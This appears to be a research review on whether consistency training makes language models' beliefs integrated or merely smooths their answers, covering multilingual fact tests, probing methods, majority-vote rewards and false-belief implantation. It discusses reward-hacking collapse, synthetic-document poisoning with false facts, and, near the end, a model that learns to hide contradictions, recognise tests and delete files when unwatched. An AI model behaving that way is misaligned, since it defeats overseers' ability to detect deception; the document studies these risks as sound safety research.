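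4. Matching behaviour, however widespread, therefore doesn't guarantee integration.

Herrmann and Levinstein offer a practical version of the second view. They propose four criteria for a representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can meet each one more or less fully.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
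- **Uniformity:** it marks truth in the same way across subjects, so one method of reading it works for both cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, when producing its output.

No single criterion is enough to show whether training unifies a model's knowledge or only smooths its answers. In one study, probes identified true statements with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". In another experiment, the direction in a model's activations that separated true statements about cities from false ones differed between positive and negated statements, which is some evidence that the model does not represent truth uniformly.

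Uniformity alone would not establish integration. A model could mark truth the same way for every subject and still mark the Nickelodeon claim as true in English and false in Spanish. Establishing integration also requires coherence, which rules out this contradiction, and use, which rules out an orderly representation that does not affect the model's output.

Schwitzgebel can accept that different arrangements may produce the same behaviour, but he rejects the first premise of the representational argument. He argues that we care what people believe because we care what they would do, feel and infer. If two friends had the same dispositions about dungarees but very different internal structures, we would still want a word for what they had in common, and "belief" is the obvious one. He replies to the objection that a scientific account should describe the mechanism by saying that such an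 account would cover only one kind of believer. An account of belief in general shouldn't exclude aliens or AI systems just because they work differently.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation, and they call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. They still argue for looking inside language models, because a model's behaviour offers limited evidence, while researchers can inspect and edit every activation. They wrote that language models did no long-term planning, which is less true now that models work as agents. But no set of behavioural tests can cover every situation, so knowing the mechanism would still help predict a model's behaviour in untested ones.

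A dispositionalist can agree with that too, and treat the mechanism as evidence about the pattern. The views then differ only about a model whose behaviour is fully unified while its information stays divided, and they may not differ even there. If the link to MTV survives and something else merely outweighs it, later fine-tuning on an unrelated subject could restore its effect. Schwitzgebel could then say that the model never had the stable pattern that belief requires. The dispute matters less in practice, because the models in the following experiments fall far short of a complete pattern, and both views would find their beliefs incompletely integrated.

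### A comparison in twelve languages

In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of training methods. They built a dataset of 58,807 facts from the Wikidata database, each with a four-option question in 12 languages, and kept 2,039 facts for testing.

On an early version of the questions, a program scored 70% by ignoring the question and picking the option that was most often correct elsewhere. A model that learned this shortcut would have given matching answers across languages without knowing the facts, because the shortcut works the same way in every language. After von Rad and colleagues replaced the wrong options, the program scored 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

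They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2, which learned mostly from English text, and Qwen2.5, which learned from many languages. They compared four methods:

- supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct answer in each language;
- DCO, which pulls the languages' answer distributions together;
- CM-Align, which pulls the other languages toward the model's behaviour in English;
- their own variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a group of sampled responses and favours those that beat the group's average.

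The GRPO variant used the correct answers to score the model's output. For each fact, the model wrote eight sets of 12 answers, with one answer per language in each set. A set earned one point per correct answer, lost half a point for each answer that was not among the options, and earned a bonus point if all 12 were correct. Agreement on a wrong answer earned nothing. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* defines consistency training as training without labelled answers, which excludes this method.

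Von Rad and colleagues tested free-form recall with KLAR, a separate set of facts for which the model must write the answer itself. KLAR covers seven of the training languages and ten others. The table's counts are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages, so they may be off by a fact or two. The last three columns give scores for the original models and changes for the others.

| Model and training | Facts right in all 12 languages | Facts wrong in all 12 | RankC | Free-form accuracy, trained languages | Free-form accuracy, other languages |
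|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, original | 35 | 31 | 57.3 | 24.6% | 13.3% |
| SFT | 37 | 22 | −0.6 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | 130 | 84 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | 88 | 33 | +1.6 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | 39 | 29 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5, original | 108 | 35 | 62.4 | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| SFT | 177 | 31 | +3.3 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | 241 | 61 | +5.9 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| CM-Align | 141 | 39 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
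| GRPO | 157 | 35 | +1.6 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

DCO improved consistency most in both models, but in Qwen2.5 this had almost no effect on average free-form recall, though accuracy fell from 53.3% to 44.6% in Russian and from 24.7% to 14.5% in Korean. The gain in RankC also hardly extended to other multiple-choice tests. It was at most half a point on BMLAMA and on Global-MMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions.

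This is close to what output smoothing predicts. von Rad and colleagues suggest that DCO mainly moves probability between answers the model can already reach, which doesn't help when a question comes without answer options. OLMo 2 is a partial exception, since DCO improved its free-form recall.

DCO also made the model consistently wrong about more facts. In OLMo 2, it increased the number of facts the model got right in every language by about 95 and the number it got wrong in every language by 53. No other method increased the second number by more than a few.

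GRPO did best at free-form recall in Qwen2.5, and CM-Align did best in OLMo 2. Access to the correct answers can't fully explain GRPO's advantage, because SFT had them too and achieved much less. But GRPO also gave the model practice in writing its own answers in the right language, while DCO only adjusted how the model ranked the options. The comparison doesn't include a version of GRPO that scored each language separately, which would help show whether comparing languages mattered.

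The scoring rule may also miss the most stable kind of division, such as when the model always answers a question correctly in English and wrongly in Swahili. If GRPO compares the total scores of the eight sets, as the printed formula implies, the totals will all be equal and the training will not correct the inconsistency.

The GRPO model may also have improved largely because it produced less incoherent output. Before training, such output was the most common kind of free-form error, and included random numbers, the word "what" and mixtures of languages. In an appendix, von Rad and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fixing this. That would help explain why Qwen2.5's accuracy in Korean nearly doubled, from 24.7% to 48.1%, even though Korean was not a training language and the model is unlikely to have learned that many new facts in it.

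After GRPO, OLMo 2's lead in English accuracy over the average of the other six trained languages grew from about 45 percentage points to 48. Von Rad and colleagues argue that the training narrowed the gap between the model's strong and weak languages, but they base this on relative gains in accuracy, which were 162% in Arabic and only 17% in English.

GRPO therefore does better than DCO on the free-form test, but much of the gain probably came from improving the model's ability to express what it knew. That is a real repair if the model had one correct association that it failed to retrieve in some languages. It is little evidence that the training resolved conflicts between associations.

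Another experiment shows that multiple-choice tests can be badly misleading. When von Rad and colleagues trained the original OLMo 2 further on translated texts, RankC rose by 1.3 points, but free-form accuracy fell by 7.5 points in the trained languages and 5.0 points in the others.

### Evidence from inside the models

von Rad and colleagues looked inside OLMo 2 for signs of a deeper change. Using the logit lens, they found that for one Spanish question, the English word "London" ranked high in the original model's later layers, while the correct Spanish word, "Londres", ranked low. After GRPO, "Londres" rose in the early layers and overtook "London" in the later ones.

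This fits the idea that the training connected a known fact to Spanish output, but it is one of a few chosen examples. Across languages that share a script with English, GRPO caused nearly as many new cases of answering in English as it fixed.

They also counted language-specific neurons, using a method called LAPE. A neuron here is one of the numbers inside an MLP. LAPE measures how often each neuron is active on text in each language and converts these frequencies into shares that add up to 1. It then calculates their entropy:

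−Σ s(k) ln s(k)

where s(k) is the share for language k. With two languages, a neuron that is equally active in both scores 0.69, and one with shares of 90% and 10% scores 0.33. LAPE labels the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores as language-specific and assigns each to the language in which it is most active.

GRPO increased the number of English-specific neurons by 38.2%, from 1,671 to 2,310. Bengali-specific neurons fell from 424 to 271, and Swahili-specific neurons fell from 337 to 232. SFT changed the counts very little. The analysis did not include DCO.

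Von Rad and colleagues suggest that GRPO made the model rely more on English as its most stable base, which other languages could then share. But the increase in English-specific neurons could also mean nearly the opposite, that English processing became more separate. These neurons are active mainly on English text, and if other languages had begun to use the neurons that process English, those neurons would have become less specific to it. LAPE also always selects 1% of the neurons, so an increase for English forces a decrease elsewhere, and the counts can't show whether specialisation fell overall.

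Von Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, because they did not alter the neurons and observe the effect. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tried this in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo. Setting language-specific neurons to values typical of the target language did not reliably improve performance, and sometimes reduced it severely. In one test on Chinese questions, Llama 3.1's share of exactly correct answers fell from 56% to 10%. A different method of identifying language-specific neurons selected a largely different set, so drawing conclusions from one method's counts is risky.

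PolyFact also found that SFT greatly increased the overlap between the attention heads that mattered for different languages, from 25% to 90% for German and French. SFT increased this overlap more than GRPO did, yet it barely improved OLMo 2's free-form recall. Sharing more attention heads across languages evidently doesn't guarantee that the model can use a fact in more languages.

### A secret number that keeps changing

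Training can also stabilise what a model reports about its state without stabilising the behaviour that should depend on that state. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, had models play a guessing game in which the model secretly chose one of ten numbers and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked, only in the copy, which number the model had chosen.

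Before any special training, GPT-4o changed the number it reported in 43% of turns, yet a second model found no contradictions in its yes-or-no answers. Consistent answers therefore don't require a fixed number. The model may have produced a new number that fit the conversation each time someone asked.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with two kinds of loss. A KL loss penalised the model when its probabilities for the ten numbers moved away from those it gave the first time they asked, and a cross-entropy loss trained it on example replies to the same question.

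| Training | Turns in which the reported number changed | Games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| KL loss | 14.0% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% |

(The paper defines the measure in the last column as the share of games without contradictions, but its discussion treats it as the share with them.)

The KL loss more than halved how often the reported number changed, but every game still contained a contradiction. Cross-entropy training did roughly the reverse. If one stored choice had controlled both the reports and the yes-or-no answers, making it more stable should have improved both. The KL loss seems more likely to have taught the model to answer one question more steadily.

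Luo and colleagues describe the reported number as the model's internal belief, but they obtained it by asking the model, and the KL loss trained the answer to that question. The lower rate of change was therefore measured on the trained task. The yes-or-no answers are the better test of integration, and the model failed it. Judging from the percentages, the test probably used only about 21 games, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 14% and 100% is too large to be chance.

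### Bets against stated beliefs

Betting is a stricter test of whether a belief guides action. If a model assigns an event a 70% probability and the market price implies 50%, the model should bet that the event will happen.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models with questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have at least $100 billion in revenue in 2027. They first measured each model's belief, either by asking for a probability or by using the probabilities it assigned to the answers "true" and "false". They then showed it the market's estimate and asked it to bet. The models bet on the side favoured by their beliefs at most 79% of the time, and in many of the tests the GPT models bet against their beliefs more than half the time.

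The models' bets did not match their stated beliefs. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so poor arithmetic is not an obvious explanation. The bets were also consistent with each other rather than random. Pal and colleagues gave the models two goals, one of which made large risks less attractive, and the directions of each model's bets under the two goals had a correlation of about 85–90%.

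Seeing the market's estimate doesn't explain why a model would bet in the opposite direction, though it might reasonably change the model's mind, especially since the prompt called the market fair. If the model moved from 70% halfway toward the market's 50%, it would still think the event more likely than the price implied. If it accepted the market's estimate completely, it would have no reason to prefer either side, and its choices would be unlikely to match so well under both goals.

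Another possible explanation is that the stated probability was never the model's real belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models can have accurate beliefs about a game and still choose poor actions. It considers a similar objection, that a different representation may govern the actions and the researchers' probe may only partly capture it. The paper argues that the model would still be failing to use accurate information it has, and that the same gap between belief and action appears when the model states its belief in words.

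On either explanation, the information behind the model's statements isn't properly guiding its actions. Elga and Rayo's access table describes this situation, with one entry for stating a probability and another for placing a bet. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they weren't. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that such a person has the belief or that they lack it. A model that says an event is 70% likely and bets against it is in a similar position.

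Such a split can occur even when the fact is simple. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in the grid experiment where the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it. When the model reasoned before acting, its moves more closely matched the beliefs the researchers had decoded, but those beliefs became less precise, so its better choices didn't come from more precise beliefs about the grid.

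These experiments tested models without consistency training, so they show a kind of division that such training would need to repair. Comparing a model's answers with each other doesn't directly address that division. Even Dragonevskiy's betting penalty only compares stated probabilities, and the model never has to place a bet.

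## Whether the training can make a model consistently wrong

When a model gives the same false answer to every wording of a question, its answers are already consistent, so consistency training does not correct them.

1. A consistency objective scores a set of answers only by how they relate to each other.
2. Answers can agree with each other and all be false.
3. A model that is consistently wrong can therefore score as well as one that is consistently right.

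Any gain in accuracy must come from something other than the consistency requirement, usually the target answer the model is trained to give. If that target is the model's own most common answer, the training helps on questions where the model was mostly right and hurts on those where it was mostly wrong.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a model answers ten wordings of a question, giving the same false answer to seven and the true answer to three. The ten answers form 45 pairs, and 24 of these agree (21 pairs of false answers and 3 pairs of true ones).

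| Training target | Pairs of answers that agree | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53% | 30% |
| The majority answer | 100% | 0% |
| The correct answer | 100% | 100% |

A developer who measured only agreement would see no difference between the last two rows.

Average accuracy can also rise while the model gets worse on some questions. Suppose a model answers 80 questions correctly under seven of ten wordings, and another 20 under only three of ten. Training it to always give its most common answer to each question could raise its overall accuracy from 62% to 80%, but it would then answer those 20 questions incorrectly under every wording. DCO had a similar effect in the PolyFact experiments, increasing both the number of facts answered consistently right and the number answered consistently wrong.

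BCT can also make a model consistently wrong. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, but switches to Canberra when a user suggests it. BCT saves the model's original answer, Sydney, and trains the model to repeat it when the prompt includes the suggestion. The model becomes consistent and harder to sway, but it now answers both prompts incorrectly.

Cases where the cue is right and the model's clean answer is wrong need not be rare. If the cue picks one of four options at random, it is right 25% of the time. For a model that answers 60% of the clean prompts correctly, such cases make up 40% × 25% = 10% of the training questions. Ignoring the cue is reasonable during training, because a random cue is not evidence. But the training is harmful if the model also learns to ignore real users who know more than it does.

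### Searching for truth by its consistency

Researchers had earlier asked whether consistency could at least reveal what a model knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, posed the underlying problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In its scenario, a model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model may have information about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to report this.

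A component called the reporter answers people's questions about the prediction. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two things the reporter might learn to be: a direct translator, which puts the model's own information into terms people understand, or a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the camera images. The two give the same answers whenever people can judge the situation correctly, so training on people's judgments can't separate them.

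Penalising contradictions between the reporter's answers would not separate them either. Someone fooled by the cameras might say that the people are safe, that nobody has entered the room and that the cameras work. These answers are consistent, so a reporter that simulates this person would not be penalised.

ARC also considered consistency between a reporter and several prediction models, and suggested penalising reporters that are consistent with many of them. This was because a human simulator mainly needs the camera images, so it might work with many predictors, while a direct translator depends on how one predictor represents the world. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a human simulator could escape the penalty by first testing whether its predictor works as expected, and answering sensibly only if it does.

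*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) was more optimistic. It argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. For example, the answer to a clear question can't be both "Yes" and "No". The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a model's activations that has this property, without using labels for the correct answers.

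For the question "Are cats mammals?", researchers run the model once with "Yes" added and once with "No" added. They adjust the two sets of activations to remove the obvious difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No". A probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. If these probabilities are p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No", the loss is

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [min(p₁, p₂)]²

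The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision.

| p₁ ("Yes") | p₂ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The probe correctly classifies cats as mammals in the first row and does the opposite in the second, but both rows have the lowest possible loss. To use the probe, someone must find out separately which of its two labels means "true".

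Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes well beyond this choice. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

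A probe that only counts words can therefore satisfy the constraint as well as one that detects truth. A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a symmetrical version of the loss. We can turn any probe into one that gives any chosen set of verdicts with the same loss by replacing both probabilities with one minus their values on each question where the verdict should change.

These theorems show that misleading probes exist, but not that training will produce them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On ordinary prompts, CCS was good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. They then randomly added "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead.

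In another test, the prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert and stated her opinion of the review. The researchers had chosen this opinion at random, and CCS learned to predict it. Even when prompts described only Alice's general attitude, almost half the probes learned her opinion on the texts that attitude applied to.

The results with Alice are more serious for consistency training because her opinions obey the same rule as the truth: she doesn't think a review is both positive and negative. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty separating a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it represents. The consistency constraint may not have contributed much to CCS's original successes, because simpler methods without it made similar predictions.

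CCS only reads a model's activations, while consistency training changes the model. But in both cases, many solutions satisfy the constraint, and training may find whichever is easiest to learn. For MedGemma, the easiest solution was to answer "Yes" to everything.

Newer methods that train models on their own consensus still have the same basic difficulty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that consensus gives no independent guarantee of correctness. It describes several refinements that make errors less likely to become entrenched, but the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

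### Rewarding the majority answer

The most widely studied of these methods uses a majority-vote reward. A program samples many solutions to one question, finds the most common final answer, and gives each solution a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise. This method compares repeated answers to a single question, whereas consistency training compares answers to different wordings or translations. But both can use the model's own majority answer as the target, so they share a weakness.

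*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that if each answer is independently correct with a probability above 50%, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of answers grows. With two possible answers and 101 samples, the majority is correct about 98% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of what the model usually answers, which helps only if that answer is right.

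*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. With two of the three training sets, the model improved on new competition problems about as much as it did when trained with correct answers. With the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems, accuracy rose for roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed.

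The reward suddenly increased at the moment of collapse. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximises the reward, since identical answers always match the majority.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that would earn the full reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that majority-vote rewards helped only the models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model, improved on science questions for a while but collapsed after 500 steps, as it converged toward a single output.

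A model can avoid this kind of collapse and still settle on a wrong answer to each hard question. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on difficult multiple-choice questions. They treated a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. Where they continued training for 300 steps, the answer never changed on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

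When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance strongly influences which one wins. In one simulation, the answer that started slightly behind won 30% of the time. A few lucky samples can put an answer ahead, and the reward then widens its lead.

One possible remedy is exploration, which here means any addition to the training that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, proved that exploration can preserve a correct minority answer, but cannot correct a wrong majority if it treats all answers alike. Suppose a model gives a false answer 70% of the time and the true one 30%. Mixing in equal chances for both, with a weight of 20%, gives

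false answer: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%

true answer: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%

The gap is smaller, but the false answer is still ahead. Reversing the order requires information that favours the true answer.

A bonus for rare answers worked as this predicts in an experiment with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It kept more correct answers among the samples and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right, but it lowered the chance that a single answer was right.

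Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, also found that agreement can keep rising without a matching gain in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Majority-vote rewards raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, but the model's answers soon agreed almost completely, and accuracy then levelled off. Weighting votes by the model's confidence and reducing the influence of questions with very few different answers raised accuracy only to 23.5%. Training on the same problems with the correct answers raised it to 62.7%, but this is best read as an upper limit because the model had seen the test answers.

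### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

Majority-vote rewards work surprisingly often, given these failures. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. This score could not have risen if the training had only reinforced each question's original majority answer.

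Their explanation is that each training step adds up the parameter changes from a whole batch of questions. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong majority therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong majorities can do serious harm if they push the parameters in the same direction.

For example, suppose a batch has 256 questions, of which 192 have a correct majority answer and 64 have a wrong one. Each correct answer pushes the parameters one unit in the same useful direction, and each wrong one pushes them one unit in some other direction. If the wrong pushes are unrelated, they mostly cancel and add up to about √64 = 8 units, compared with 192 useful ones. If they all point the same way, they add up to 64 units.

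Wilson and colleagues measured these directions in five models. The errors from wrong majorities were about as unrelated to each other as the errors from random rewards, so on average the majority-vote reward changed the models in the same direction as correct answers did.

They also took correct grades for the models' responses and reversed some of them. Reversing about 20% at random did not change the direction of training. When they instead chose the same share by a rule based on response length, the cosine similarity between the training direction and the correct direction fell from about 1 to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the similarity fell to −0.13, so the training pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

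An experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests a similar conclusion. They replaced some correct answers in the training data with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers were wrong, but Llama models did worse once half were wrong.

Training on other questions can also correct a model's wrong majority answers. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with majority-vote rewards for 20 steps and tested it on difficult problems that were not part of the training. Its majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems before training, and 13 of those answers were right afterwards. Training with correct answers still worked better. Across all of MATH-500, it raised the share of correct majority answers from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority-vote rewards raised it to 77.2%.

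Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on widely shared misconceptions. They also expect it to fail when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. The results of Hwang and colleagues, who trained repeatedly on small sets of questions, fit this second prediction.

Consistency training on facts may be more prone to both problems. If a model's majority answer across ten wordings of a question is wrong, the model is trained towards that wrong answer ten times, and these errors are unlikely to cancel out. Errors about different facts can also share a cause. For example, a model that assumes a country's most famous city is its capital will be wrong about Australia, Turkey and Brazil.

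### False beliefs that pass tests of integration

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. They did not use consistency training, but their results show how well a model can integrate a falsehood, beyond giving matching wrong answers, when its training data consistently supports that falsehood.

For each fact, a language model wrote tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, set in a world where the fact was true. Slocum and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F.

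The researchers tested whether the model used the implanted facts in situations unlike the training documents. For the cake example, the tasks included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model generally used the implanted facts, except some of the most absurd ones.

Most of the beliefs also survived direct challenges. In one test, researchers told the model in the prompt that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model pointed out, over four turns, contradictions that the false fact would cause. The trained model often defended the false fact with supporting details from the invented world. Its activations for the more plausible false facts resembled those for true statements.

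Training on varied documents was important to this success, and training on paraphrases of one description did not generalise as well. Telling the model the false fact in a prompt also changed how it performed tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) strengthened this effect by training a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but they held up less well under repeated challenge than beliefs implanted by training on documents.

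These experiments show that a model can integrate a false belief, so that it guides the model's actions, inferences and replies to objections. The model would pass a test that checks only whether these are consistent with each other.

Blatantly false beliefs were still harder to integrate. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when the real law is an inverse square, ended up with a fragmented belief. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

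The false law probably failed to spread because it conflicts with so much of the model's knowledge of physics. Few facts conflict with the false claim that a particular golfer rejected a move to a rival league. Coherence with a model's other knowledge can therefore help expose an absurd claim, but it offers much less protection against a plausible one.

### Losing a warning sign

Contradictions help people notice that a model is unreliable. In the example with seven false answers and three true ones, someone who tries two of the ten wordings at random will see conflicting answers 47% of the time, and someone who tries three will see them 70% of the time. After training toward the majority, neither will see a conflict, and the false answer will look as dependable as a true one.

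A program that automatically selects the best of several answers can recover from a wrong majority only if at least one answer is correct. Hwang and Hwang point out that it can't help once training has removed the correct answer from the samples.

The loss would be more serious if a model were deceiving people. Investigators often detect a lie because two parts of a story conflict. A model that had learned to remove such conflicts could give the same false account however investigators questioned it.

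Pres and colleagues raise the related concern that people judging whether a model's explanations are consistent with its behaviour may reward explanations that merely sound plausible. The model could then learn to satisfy its judges without becoming more honest.

They also describe a deeper worry that training a model to be consistent across many situations may encourage it to form a stable representation of itself, including how it tends to behave and how people treat it. This could help it recognise when people are training or testing it. If its consistent policy was to appear safe under scrutiny, it could anticipate their checks and pursue harmful goals more effectively.

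Pres and colleagues don't regard these concerns as decisive. They think that a consistent model that describes its own behaviour reliably should be easier to oversee, and that it might report an intention to deceive. They also expect deception to become harder to keep up if the training covers a wide enough range of situations. They still consider it essential to test separately for deception and for awareness of being tested.

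Their reply is persuasive when the training compares what a model says with what it does. Suppose a model claims that it never deletes files without permission, but deletes them when it thinks nobody is watching. The comparison reveals this contradiction only if it includes one of those deletions. If the training uses only interviews, the model can give the same denial each time and be rewarded for consistency. A model that recognises the test situations and behaves well in all of them would also pass. The training therefore protects against this kind of deception only if it covers the behaviour that a deceptive model would try hardest to hide.

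Developers can keep some of the evidence by recording how the model's answers varied before training. If the model used to give conflicting answers to a question and now answers it consistently, developers have reason to check the answer, unless the training supplied independent evidence for it.

### Comparing safeguards

The table shows four safeguards applied to two questions. For the first question, the model gives a false answer to seven of ten wordings and the true answer to the other three. For the second, it gives the same false answer to all ten wordings.

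| Safeguard | Seven of ten wrong | All ten wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only if at least eight answers agree | Leaves the answers as they are | Reinforces the error | Skips many inconsistent questions |
| Train toward a correct label | Corrects all ten | Corrects all ten | Someone must know the answer |
| Anchor on the most reliable wording | Corrects all ten only if that wording gets the true answer | Leaves the error | Needs evidence about reliability |
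| Train the model to say it doesn't know if fewer than eight agree | Replaces all ten with "I don't know" | Leaves the error | Loses some correct answers |

Filtering can help without labels. Shafayat and colleagues greatly delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the DAPO problems with the strongest majorities. But this kind of filter mainly removes questions on which the model is uncertain, so confident misconceptions remain in the training data.

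Freezing the targets can also prevent a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as fixed targets, which made training more stable without reducing performance much. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that although fixed targets were almost as accurate as targets from the current model, training on them produced much less of the change that training on correct answers would have produced.

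**Labels** are the only safeguard in the table that corrects a unanimous error, and a few can be useful even when labelling everything is impractical. Shafayat and colleagues needed correct answers for only 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, to detect when accuracy had peaked and stop training. Such a sample can reveal a general decline, but it won't show which answers outside it are wrong.

**Anchoring** spreads the chosen source's errors as well as its correct answers, which is why English accuracy fell when DCO anchored on Swahili.

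Abstention warns users of a disagreement they would not otherwise see, but a strict rule can make a model much less useful. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the model never gave the same answer to more than seven of the ten wordings, so it would abstain on every question. It would avoid 20 wrong majority answers but lose 80 right ones.

A better response would give the majority answer and state 80% confidence, because 80% of those answers are right. But Pres and colleagues note that training a model to state its confidence accurately requires an outside source of truth to measure how often its answers were correct.
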